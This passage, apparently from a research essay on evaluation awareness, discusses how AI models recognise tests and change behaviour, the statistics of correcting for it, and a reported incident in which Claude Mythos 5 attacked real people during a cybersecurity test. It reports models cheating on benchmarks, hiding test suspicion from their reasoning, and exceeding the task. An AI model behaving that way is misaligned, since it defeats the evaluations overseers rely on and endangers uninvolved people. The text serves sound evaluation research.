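An auditor might try to use only the runs in which the model did not suspect a test. If those are 4% of the total, 1,000 runs would leave 40, which is enough to estimate a rate to within about 21 percentage points. Getting within one point would take about 460,000 total runs. The 40 would also be a biased sample, because something about them made the test less obvious. And a model's written reasoning may not mention its suspicion. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos model found it recognizing tests and adjusting its behavior without leaving any trace in its reasoning. It also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment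 without substantial further experiments.

### How far the rates move

How much noticing a test changes a model's behavior matters more than how often models notice one. In the experiment by peralice described at the start, which estimates this effect directly, adding a sentence about a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. An adjustment that suits one model may therefore be badly wrong for the next. The comparison covers one environment and measures the effect of being told about a test. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence, so its cheating rate when it suspects nothing could be above 34%.

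In a related measurement on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how strongly the model's internal state connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. By this measure, awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed or in which direction. In the formula, $a$ is then partly known, but $r_s-r_n$ is not.

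Apollo Research (2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use testing methods that minimize the risk of deception by the model, and to include safety margins that account for uncertainty in their risk assessments. Nobody can say how wide a margin to leave for a model's awareness of being tested without an estimate of how much that awareness changes the measured rates.

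The error can go in either direction, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in real use. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid.

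Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, and models from other companies gave similar results. This suggests that the attacks are not just a side effect of artificial tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
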